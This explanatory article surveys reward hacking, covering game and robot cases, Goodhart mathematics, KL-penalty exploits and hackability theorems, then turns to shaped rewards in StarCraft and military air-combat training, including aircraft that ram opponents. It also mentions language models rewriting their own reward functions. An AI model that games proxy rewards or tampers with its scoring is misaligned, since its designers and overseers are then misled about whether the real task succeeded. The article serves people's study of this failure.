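# Reward hacking in military and civilian AI: how optimisers pursue the wrong objective in large, complex state spaces

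## What reward hacking is

Reward hacking happens when a system that maximises a numerical objective scores well through behaviour that does not serve, or even harms, its designers' purpose. Many authors call it specification gaming. The best-known cases come from video games and simulated robots, but the problem can arise whenever people train software against a score that stands in for something harder to measure, such as a patient's health or the success of a military mission. It is related to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it.

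### Learning from a score

Much of the research concerns reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. A program (the agent) acts on its surroundings (the environment) and receives a number that rates what happened. It is not given examples with the right answers attached, as it would be in supervised learning, the more familiar method.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the cycle. At each step the agent receives the *state*, a description of the current situation. In a boat-racing game, this might be the boat's position and speed and its rivals' positions. The *state space* is the set of all possible states. The agent then takes an *action*, such as turning left, and the environment returns the next state and a *reward*, which is a single number. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, sometimes partly at random. Over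 many attempts, training changes the policy in whatever way brings more reward.

More reward means more in the long run. The quantity that counts is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones marked down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Only the present reward counts when γ is 0, while distant rewards count nearly as much as immediate ones when it is close to 1. Most environments involve chance, so training aims to maximise the *expected return*, the average return over the ways events might go. Bista gives the example of a drone that provides communications and is low on battery. Hovering over a dense cluster of users earns the most reward at that moment, but flying to the charging station can earn more over the whole mission.

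The system's behaviour in this scheme depends on the reward, which people have to write. Ideally, they would maximise the *true reward*, a measure of what they actually want. Laidlaw's talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as an unknown function "that you can't really write down". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour, gives two reasons why designers settle for something else. The outcome they want may be too rare for a program to learn from, as with a breakthrough in a research project, or too hard to describe exactly, as with a suitably polite tone of conversation. Designers therefore write a *proxy reward*, a number they can compute, and the system maximises that.

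In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing for policymakers, Rudner and Toner (2021) use the example of a robot that has to move a mug to distinguish three levels of specification. The ideal specification is everything the designer wants: the mug in its new place, within a certain time, with nothing broken. The design specification is the formula in the software, which might encourage the robot to keep its distance from other objects and subtract points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong spot. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does. In reward hacking, the revealed behaviour departs from the ideal specification because it satisfies the design specification.

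Many proxies work. Image classifiers became useful by making as few errors as possible on a fixed set of labelled pictures, which is a proxy for classifying any picture correctly. Bad proxies can also cause problems where no computer is involved. Rudner and Toner also recount the case of a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handlers rewarded it with fish for each piece of trash it brought them. The dolphin stored trash in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces to exchange for fish.

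### The boat that did not finish

The standard example in machine learning is a boat race, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people understand the aim of the computer game CoastRunners to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and gives no direct credit for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning.

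The trained policy took the boat into an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and kept knocking over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a boat circling in the lagoon hits a target every 10 steps, each target is worth one point, the circling can go on for ever, and the discount factor is 0.99. The first point is then worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, the second is worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.818, and the whole series adds up to 0.99¹⁰ / (1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 9.5. If the boat instead heads straight for the finish, hits nothing on the way and collects a bonus of B points at step 50, that bonus is worth 0.99⁵⁰ × B, or about 0.605B. Finishing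 is worth more than circling only if B is greater than about 15.6.

A designer might set the bonus at 10, reasoning that ten points for finishing is better than one point for a target. Under that reward the loop is worth 9.5 and the race about 6.1, so circling is the better policy, and longer or more skilful training would only make the boat circle more reliably. Changing the discount factor does not fix this. At 0.999 the loop is worth about 99, and the bonus has to exceed roughly 105. At 0.9 the loop is worth only about half a point, but a bonus 50 steps away shrinks to almost nothing, so the bonus must again be above 100.

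### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking by where the fault lies. In some cases the reward itself is wrong, so the behaviour is legitimate under the scoring rules but useless for the purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) retells a Lego-stacking experiment in which researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. A fuller reward would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but it is easy to leave out one such condition.

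In other cases the reward is reasonable, but the environment has a flaw that the optimiser can exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which early versions of the playground had no boundary. The hiders, who had a head start, learned to grab a movable wall and run away from the seekers forever, holding the wall behind them to block the view. The researchers did want to reward winning at hide-and-seek, but they hadn't specified that the players must stay in the playground.

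The division helps designers choose a repair, since a bad reward calls for a new reward and an exploitable environment calls for walls or a bug fix. But the categories overlap, as Dharna and colleagues acknowledge. The hide-and-seek team both enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it, so that case could fit either category. So could a StarCraft exploit that researchers fixed by changing the simulator, since a penalty would also have worked. The categories overlap because the fault can lie in the combination of reward and environment, as it does in the invented boat race. With a finishing bonus of 10, the designer can raise the bonus to 16 and leave the lagoon alone. Or the designer can keep the reward and stop the targets from reappearing. A boat that stays in the lagoon then collects three points, worth about 2.5 after discounting, so racing to the finish earns more. Similarly,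 a reviewer who saw the scoring rules of CoastRunners but not the map would have had little reason to object to them.

Krakovna and colleagues avoid the difficulty by counting the reward, the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as parts of a single *task specification*. On their account, even a simulator bug is a false assumption about how the world works, one the designer probably didn't realise they were making. Outside a simulator, a specification for managing road traffic might likewise wrongly assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes.

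### Telling it apart from other failures

A machine learning system's failure counts as reward hacking if the system met the objective its designers stated and missed the intended outcome *because* it met that objective. The boat's failure meets both conditions, since the circling that earned the points also kept it from the finish.

Tampering with the reward signal fails the first part of the test, because it does not meet the objective as the designers wrote it. A program that overwrote the score in the game's memory would get a high score without hitting any targets. Krakovna and colleagues treat tampering as a separate problem, because designers commonly assume that the agent's actions cannot affect the specification. That assumption holds in a sealed simulation but may not hold in the real world, where the reward function is stored on a computer or the preferences are in somebody's head.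 The boundary with reward hacking then becomes hard to draw. A navigation system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easy to reach is changing the preferences by which they will judge it, but it is also giving directions that they will like. There is some experimental evidence of outright tampering, though it is limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which language models rewrote their own reward functions after training on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. They did so at rates below one per cent in environments held back from training, and the training conditions were artificial, but further training against the behaviour did not eliminate it.

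Reward hacking also differs from failure on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the boat's reward for finishing is sound, but every training course has its finish line to the east. On a new course with the finish to the west, the boat heads east and scores badly by its own reward. This is not reward hacking, because the boat fails to meet its stated objective. Researchers call one form of this failure goal misgeneralisation, in which models pursue unintended objectives "despite correct training feedback" (*Proof-of-Use*, 2025). More varied training courses might help this boat, but a better reward would not.

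Ordinary software faults usually lower the score as well as the performance. Bista's chapter on common failures lists reward hacking separately from hidden simulator bugs, off-by-one errors and numerical breakdowns in training. A bug can still enable a reward hack. An error in a simulator's physics is an ordinary fault while it only makes results inaccurate, but it becomes part of a reward hack once training settles on behaviour that exploits it to score. The word "because" in the test excludes cases such as a boat that scores well but fails to finish when the game crashes, since the score did not cause the failure.

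Human misuse is not reward hacking, because when someone gives a system a harmful goal and it achieves that goal, the outcome is the intended one. Rudner and Toner note that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm if its designer is malicious or indifferent. Reward hacking also does not require deception. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking emerges in language models, argues that an imperfect reward and enough optimisation pressure can produce it in an otherwise well-behaved model that has no hidden goal and no strategy to mislead.

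A weakness of this test is that someone has to say what the intended outcome was. Laidlaw remarks that reward hacking is more or less something people "know when they see", and that the lack of a good formal definition has held back work on remedies. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) defines it broadly as good performance on the proxy and poor performance on the true reward, which leaves open how poor the performance must be. Stricter definitions compare how the two rewards rank pairs of policies. Usage also varies. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for exploits that a model learns in training and "specification gaming" for those that appear once it is in use, but notes that the first often leads to the second.

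### Why the same process makes discoveries

In March 2016 the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. Its 37th move in the second game had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, according to DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. The move was a shoulder hit, which players learn to make on the third or fourth line of the board, and AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Commentators at first took it for a mistake, as Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond*, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Move 37 came from the same kind of process that found the lagoon in CoastRunners, a search through possible behaviour, guided by a score, with no preference for what people usually do. In Go, winning under the rules is both what the program maximises and what its designers want, so an unexpected way of winning is a discovery. The score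 in CoastRunners did not match what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped Lego block on a single spectrum and say that there is no objective way to distinguish between such solutions. Strangeness does not distinguish them either, since a filter that rejected any move an expert found bizarre would also have rejected Move 37.

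## Why large state spaces make a wrong objective more dangerous

Someone has to compare a result with what the system was meant to do to tell a useful surprise, such as Move 37, from a useless one, such as the flipped Lego block. People can do that when there are few results to check. But the number of possible situations doubles with each additional yes-or-no feature of the environment, so it soon exceeds what anyone could inspect.

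### Counting the states

A system described by 30 two-valued features (a door is open or shut, a sensor works or has failed) has 2³⁰ possible states, or about 1.07 billion. A test team that checks a million different states covers about 0.1 per cent of them. With 40 features, the same million checks cover less than one state in a million.

Testers can cover part of a large state space by sampling states in proportion to how often they occur, but they can still miss rare, dangerous ones. If a dangerous class of states has a probability of one in a million, the probability that a team drawing 100,000 states at random misses it is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000, or about 0.905. The team would need about three million draws for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the class at least once.

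A dangerous state that rarely appears in random tests might be harmless if the system in service also moved through its states at random, but an optimiser can reach it routinely. Suppose the state arises only when 20 switches are all in particular positions. Random settings produce it about once in a million tries, since 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million. Suppose too that the proxy reward rises a little with each switch that is in position. A program that flips each switch once, and keeps the flips that raise its score, reaches the dangerous state after 21 evaluations, one for the starting position and one for each switch. The trained policy then goes there every time it runs. The one-in-a-million figure was correct for the test team's random samples, but it doesn't measure how often this policy visits the state.

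The example depends on the reward rising as more switches are put in position. If the reward changed only once all 20 were in position, the program would have nothing to guide its search and would be about as unlikely as the testers to find that state.

### How choosing the best score selects for error

A proxy can also mislead when it is accurate on average and no single state is especially dangerous. Write the proxy score U of an option as its true value V plus an error X:

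U = V + X

Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected error is zero for an option picked at random but positive for the option with the highest score, because a large positive error raises the score. Since V and X have the same distribution, they contribute equally to a high score on average, so an option with score u has an expected true value of u/2 and an expected error of u/2.

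The best-scoring option out of 100 has an average score of about 3.55, with 1.77 each from true value and error. Out of a million options, the best score averages about 6.88, with 3.44 from each. The wider search nearly doubles the true value of the selected option, but a designer who treated the score as the true value would overestimate it by 3.44 on average instead of 1.77. The selected option also falls further short of the best one available, since the highest true value among a million options averages about 4.86.

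The split is even because V and X have equal variances. In general, the true value's expected share of the score is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). If the error's standard deviation is twice that of the true value, the expected share is only a fifth of the winning score.

### When large errors are not rare enough

The normal distribution is forgiving because its extreme values are very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens with other kinds of error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if

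e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ (for x of at least 1) is heavy-tailed. The table shows the average result of picking the best score for each error distribution, with the true value still standard normal.

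| Options compared | Error | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Normal | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000,000 | Normal | 6.88 | 3.44 |
| 100 | Heavy-tailed | about 6.7 | about 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | Heavy-tailed | about 135 | about 0.04 |

When the error is heavy-tailed, searching a million options instead of a hundred makes the outcome worse. A million options rarely include a true value above 5, but they do include errors above 100. The search therefore nearly always selects the option with the largest error, and its true value is close to that of a random pick.

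Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the error is independent of the true value. If the error has a slightly stronger form of heavy tail, and that tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, then as the score threshold rises, the expected true value of the options above it falls back towards the average of all options. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound.

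Their main target is a common safeguard in training language models. Developers often subtract a penalty for departing from the model they started with, and measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Here Q(x) is the probability of outcome x under the original model and P(x) its probability under the new one. The penalty can fail because a policy can produce enormous scores rarely enough to keep the divergence small. The error in the table exceeds 1,000 with probability one in a billion. A policy that produces such errors 1 per cent of the time raises its average score by at least about 10, with a divergence of about 0.15. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 times, it gains at least as much with a divergence of about 0.0003. When scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore have an arbitrarily high average score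 and almost no divergence from the original model.

The available evidence on whether real scoring systems behave like this is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two fairly small reward models, which are programs trained to score a language model's answers. One model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores for 30,000 random strings were harder to classify. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings found only modest rewards, but it could cover only a tiny part of the possible strings.

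The favourable result for light-tailed error also assumes that the error is independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true value is standard normal and the proxy is exactly right for every option whose true value lies outside the range from −1 to 1. Inside that range, the error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2. About one option in a billion scores above 6 because it is truly excellent, while about one in 800 does so because it is mediocre and overrated. Nearly all the top scores therefore belong to mediocre options. Kwa and colleagues also favour this kind of dependence as the explanation for an earlier finding that language models got worse when developers optimised them too hard against small reward models, even though the scores of such reward models appear to be light-tailed.

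### Leaving something out of the objective

Many rewards are bad because they omit things that matter, rather than because of random error. Often the designer has measured some things well and left others out, and larger worlds contain more things to leave out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes that a person cares about and a proxy that counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point increasing one attribute requires decreasing another.

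Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designer values the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The resource limit caps the sum of the squares of these four amounts at 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the proxy counts only those two.

Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at about 6.8 each, and no attribute can go below zero. The total value is about 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises at first and peaks at 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy score is then 10 and can still go up, so the system continues. It stops when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The proxy score and the total are then both about 14.1, the highest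 possible proxy score but a lower total than at the start. Somebody who watched only the first half would have seen the proxy and the true value rise together.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, if optimisation converges, it pushes every attribute omitted from the objective to its minimum, because the system can trade any remaining amount of an omitted attribute for more of one the objective includes. The harm depends on how low that minimum is. In the example, the loss stops growing once diversity and well-being reach zero.

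They also give the exact condition under which the loss has no limit. For any level of utility, the states that are both feasible and at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, because each further gain in a counted attribute adds less utility but still reduces other attributes. The condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy, whichever attributes it omits, drives utility below any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

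The result depends on the proxy being fixed and the system being able to change the attributes the proxy omits. If the system could hold all of those attributes constant, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy would be a real gain. People could also keep revising the proxy to include the attributes that matter most at each point. This works if the system does not move too far between revisions and does not waste resources. Without the assumption about waste, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can offer a guarantee only if the system is switched off immediately, which yields no benefit.

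### When two rewards disagree about policies

These examples rest on particular distributions and resource limits. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe whatever path the training takes. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward R₁, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy R₂. The pair of rewards is *hackable* relative to a set of policies Π if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

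J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, meaning that no switch that raises the proxy return can lower the true one.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true reward of 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the rewards are unhackable over the eight possible choices of rooms. The proxy scores some better and worse choices equally, but it never scores a worse choice above a better one.

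This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability one half and does nothing otherwise, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy returns are 0.5 and 0, but the true returns are 0.5 and 1. The main theorem in the paper generalises this. If Π contains an open set, and R₁ and R₂ are unhackable and non-trivial on Π, then for all π and π′ in Π

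J₁(π) ≥ J₁(π′) ⇔ J₂(π) ≥ J₂(π′).

A reward is non-trivial if it does not give every policy the same return. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy and all policies with only slightly different action probabilities. So when the system can adjust its action probabilities freely, even within a narrow range, the only non-trivial proxies that can never mislead it are those that rank all its policies exactly as the true reward does.

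The proof uses the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all pairs, of the pair's reward times its occupancy. Each reward therefore defines a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and moving a policy in that direction raises its return. If the two rewards rank policies differently, some small move raises the return under one and lowers it under the other, and an open set contains policies that differ by such a move. Considering only policies with close to the best proxy score does not rule this out, because the set of those policies also contains an open set.

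The other main theorem is more encouraging. As originally published, it covered any finite set of policies that includes at least two with different occupancy measures. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this condition is too weak. Under the corrected theorem, if the policy set Π is finite and the occupancy measures of its policies do not all lie on one line, then for every reward R₁ there is a non-trivial reward R₂ such that R₁ and R₂ are unhackable but not equivalent. So under these conditions, there is always a proxy that loses some of the information in the true reward without reversing any of its rankings.

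A set of two policies shows why the correction was necessary. A proxy must either rank them as the true reward does (equivalent), rank them the other way round (hackable), or score them equally (trivial). The same holds for any number of policies whose occupancy measures lie on one line, since a tie between two of them forces a tie between all. With three policies whose occupancy measures do not lie on one line, a proxy can also keep the best policy on top and score the other two equally. The correction leaves the broader conclusions of Skalse and colleagues intact.

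### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Several authors conclude that reward hacking cannot be avoided, but what they prove under that name differs a good deal.

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) argues that with large task spaces and finite samples "reward hacking is globally inevitable". The paper models alignment as people and AI systems exchanging messages until they nearly agree about a set of objectives. If they learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, and those beliefs differ by a small amount ν, they can need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can begin. When the difference is as small as e^(−D), where D is the number of states, the number of samples grows like e^D, which is about 10 trillion for only 30 states. Ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power face a milder version of the problem, because for a broad class of methods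 the amount they must communicate in the worst case grows in proportion to D.

These results concern what overseers can miss. The exponential figure comes from choosing a difference that becomes exponentially small as the state space grows. If a class of states instead has a fixed probability of one in a million, finding it takes on the order of a million samples, however many other states there are. The proof also doesn't involve training a policy, so it cannot establish that an optimiser will reach the states that overseers missed. In the example with the 20 switches, whether the optimiser reached such states depended on whether the reward led to them. Nayebi's practical advice, to concentrate oversight on the parts of the state space that matter most for safety, does not require proof that an optimiser will reach the missed states.

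Wang and Huang (2026) reach a similar conclusion using an economic model in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In the model, a system divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, but its evaluators measure only some of them. The system is motivated partly by the evaluation and partly by priorities it has absorbed from its designer. They prove that the system never divides its effort ideally, and that under certain symmetry conditions it puts too little effort into every unmeasured dimension.

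Suppose there are two equally important dimensions, evaluators measure only one, and quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation and the system's absorbed priorities count equally, the system gives 80 per cent of its effort to the measured dimension and 20 per cent to the other. Total quality is then about 1.34, 5 per cent below the 1.41 that the ideal, an even split, would give. This meets the paper's definition of reward hacking, but most users would still be far better off with the system than without it, whereas the boat in CoastRunners never finished its race.

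Wang and Huang's more worrying argument is that the dimensions of quality can grow faster than the number of tools. A system has at least one dimension for each tool, plus one for each pair of tools that affect each other. If every pair does, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluation budget that grows only in proportion to the number of tools will cover a shrinking share of the dimensions. They allow that their result does not apply when evaluation covers every dimension, as formal verification might, but they consider this unrealistic for general AI.

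The theorem about open sets of policies is the most general of these results, and it also uses the strictest definition of hackability. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the true reward's ranking of a single pair of policies, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to produce either policy. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning its job, yet a policy that did so and left the dishes dirty would count against the proxy. They suggest ignoring reversals below some size, or weighting them by how likely training is to encounter them. They also write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. Later work instead defines reward hacking through the correlation between the proxy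 and the true reward.

In the cleaning robot example, a reversal affects the result only when the robot has to choose between the two policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. Suppose each of the three rooms is truly worth 1, but the proxy gives 3 for the kitchen and 1 for each of the others. The rewards are hackable because the proxy scores cleaning only the kitchen above cleaning the other two rooms, 3 to 2, while the true reward scores it below, 1 to 2. A robot with enough battery for the whole house still cleans all three rooms, which is the best policy under either reward. If the battery lasts only for the kitchen or for the other two rooms, the proxy leads the robot to clean the kitchen and leave two rooms dirty.

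For many purposes, the important question is whether the trained policy is worse than the one people would otherwise have used. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies: the best policy under a repaired reward and a reference policy, which is a known way of behaving used for comparison. Under the conditions of its theorem, the optimised policy does at least as well as the reference under the true reward, so the repaired and true rewards are unhackable on that set of two, though they may still be hackable on a larger set.

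Restricting a system to a finite set of policies does not by itself bring this kind of safety. If a system has two possible actions in each of 1.07 billion states, the number of policies that never act at random is finite but has more than 320 million digits. The theorem on finite sets guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but not that a designer will find it. The proof starts from the true reward and changes it gradually until two policies tie, so it requires the reward that the designer could not write down. The resulting proxy might also differ from the true reward only by ranking those two policies equally. If a system instead chooses among eight approved plans, people can compare all eight and check whether the proxy puts any of them in the wrong order.

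A proxy that is almost right can still do great harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent passes through an intermediate state on the way to its goal. The proxy matches the true reward everywhere except at the intermediate state, where it adds a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Suppose the goal is worth 1,000 and the agent can reach it only once every 100 steps. Pursuing the goal earns an average of 10 per step. Staying at the intermediate state earns 50 per step under the proxy, so the policy that maximises the proxy stays there and never reaches the goal.

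## Rewards for partial progress

In the last example, the agent stopped at an intermediate state because the proxy gave a small reward for being there. Designers often add such rewards on purpose. In a long task, an untrained program may almost never reach the end by chance. If the only reward comes at the end, every policy the program tries looks equally bad, so it has nothing to learn from. Researchers call this the sparse-reward problem.

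The usual remedy is a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for partial progress. The reward that rose with each of the 20 switches in the earlier example was one. But points for progress and points for success count the same in training. If a policy can keep collecting points for progress without finishing, a policy that never finishes may earn the highest total.

### NetHack and StarCraft

NetHack is a dungeon-exploration game from 1987. To win, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a randomly generated dungeon and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but Dharna and colleagues explain that wins are too rare to provide a usable learning signal. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which counts monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and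 repeatedly killed monsters there, making no progress towards the amulet.

A similar problem arose in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate program controls each unit in a battle, and the overall goal is to win as many battles as possible. The default reward gives points for damage and kills, with a bonus for victory. In the version that *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists, victory is worth 200 points and each enemy death 10. Some enemies have shields that absorb damage and recover after some time out of combat. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the trained policies repeatedly let these shields recover and damaged them again, instead of killing the enemies when they had the chance.

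*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a case in which further training on a shaped reward made a team worse at winning. The team's three units, which shoot from a distance, faced five that are stronger at close quarters, so a good tactic was to fire, retreat and fire again. After a short period of training, the team won almost every battle. Later, its average return rose quickly while its win rate fell and became unstable.

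Killing all five enemies and winning earns 250 points in bonuses. If each point of damage earns one point of reward, a team can earn as much without a kill or a win by removing 250 points of regenerated shield. The benchmark's sparse option, which gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, closes this loophole but brings back the original difficulty. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward* also uses an intermediate version that keeps the rewards for victory and kills but drops the one tied to enemy health. A unit can die only once, so the team cannot earn the reward for killing it more than once.

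Rewards for exploration can fail in the same way. Dharna and colleagues describe how a programmer named Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. The agent soon left its starting room but then stayed near some animated water and flowers, because the animation kept producing screens that counted as new. Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for novelty, after which the agent explored the rest of the map.

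### Air-combat rewards, term by term

Simulated air combat has the same difficulty, since a program must manoeuvre well for some time before it can take a useful shot. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, trained pairs of aircraft to fight at long range with missiles. They argue that the final result alone makes exploration very inefficient and training unstable. Their reward combines three terms:

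r = 0.3 × result + 0.4 × advantage + 0.3 × threat

The result is 1,000 for a victory, −1,000 for a defeat and 0 for a draw, paid at the end. The advantage term pays at every step:

advantage = (1 − θ/π) · e^(−d/D)

Here θ is the angle between the aircraft's direction of flight and the line to the nearest enemy, d is the distance to that enemy, and D is a fixed distance scale. The term is largest when the nose points straight at a nearby enemy. The threat term applies only when a missile is approaching, and its penalty grows as the missile gets closer.

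An obvious exploit would be for the aircraft to keep its nose on the enemy and never fire. The main protection against this is the size of the reward for the final result. After weighting, victory is worth 300 and the advantage term at most 0.4 per step, so perfect pursuit takes at least 750 steps to match a victory. A battle can last 15 minutes, so at one decision per second, perfect pursuit throughout would earn up to 360 before discounting, slightly more than an immediate win. Li, Gao and colleagues report no such stalling, and their aircraft's win rate settled at about 90 per cent in training.

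Endless pursuit is an exploit only if the designer wanted something else, such as shooting the enemy down. Tasbas, Sahin and Ure (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques*, give the agent up to 1 point per step for sitting behind the enemy, deduct a point if the aircraft collide, and give no separate reward for a kill. They define the aim as getting behind the enemy and following it as much as possible, so a policy that does this indefinitely achieves that aim.

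#### Ramming

In *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2024) trained an aircraft with one missile to chase an opponent, lock on and fire. At every step, the aircraft loses points in proportion to its distance from the opponent and to the angle between its flight path and the opponent. It also loses 4 points for flying too high or too low and 6 for launching a missile, which discourages wasted shots. It gains 800 points for a missile hit but none for destroying the opponent by ramming.

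The paper reports that the trained agent learned to bring the opponent down by ramming it, which was unwanted, as well as by hitting it with a missile. Ramming earns less than a missile hit because it does not receive the 800 points, but other terms in the reward still favour it. Flying straight at the opponent reduces the distance and angle penalties, and if the collision ends the episode, it ends the penalties too. Ramming could therefore be the best policy available to an agent that has not yet learned to lock on and fire.

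These penalties also make the total reward a poor measure of success. The table gives some of the paper's results against a circling opponent, counting only missile hits as successes.

| Training method | Hit rate | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's method, adaptive version | 96.5% | −1,187 |
| DSAC-v2 | 0% | −1,198 |
| E-SAC | 73.5% | −1,599 |
| SAC | 76.0% | −2,030 |
| Behaviour cloning | 65.0% | −3,055 |

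DSAC-v2, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm, never hit the opponent, yet its return was almost equal to the best method's and well above those of three methods that hit in 65 to 76 per cent of trials. Li, Zuo and colleagues explain that DSAC-v2 kept close to the opponent, whereas behaviour cloning, which only imitates expert examples, tended to lose control as its errors built up. The bonus of 800 for a hit was also small compared with the penalties, which ran into the thousands.

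#### Boundaries and survival

In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) trained separate policies for fighting and escaping. The fighting policy receives between 1 and 2 points for a kill, with more for attacking from behind. It loses 2 points for being shot down, 2 for destroying a friendly aircraft and 5 for leaving the combat area. They set the boundary penalty at 5 so that an aircraft that destroys two opponents and then leaves the area ends with a negative total, since the two kills earn at most 4 points.

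This is a precaution, and the paper does not present it as a response to an observed exploit. It works for the two-against-two battles used in training. With three opponents, the kills could earn 6 points and the breach penalty would no longer cancel them, so the designer would have to recalculate the penalty or replace it with a constraint that no number of kills can outweigh. Selmonaj and colleagues included ammunition in the kill reward to encourage efficiency, but the printed formula adds the share of ammunition already spent, so a kill is worth more after wasted shots.

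Selmonaj and colleagues do report a failure for the escaping policy. The version they kept contains only penalties, but they also tested small rewards at every step. One alternative gave 0.1 for being more than 13 kilometres from the opponents and deducted 0.1 for being within 6 kilometres. Another also considered speed, because a faster aircraft should be harder to catch. Both led to slightly shorter survival times in training than penalties alone. In later tests, aircraft trained with the speed version were defeated more often and left the area more often. They explain that an aircraft could collect enough of these rewards to keep a positive total even after it was destroyed.

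The discount factor of 0.95 makes the problem worse because it shrinks future penalties. After discounting, an aircraft that earns 0.1 per step for 30 steps and then flies out of the area gains about 1.57 points and loses about 1.07. It therefore scores about half a point more than an aircraft that survives at a middle distance and earns nothing.

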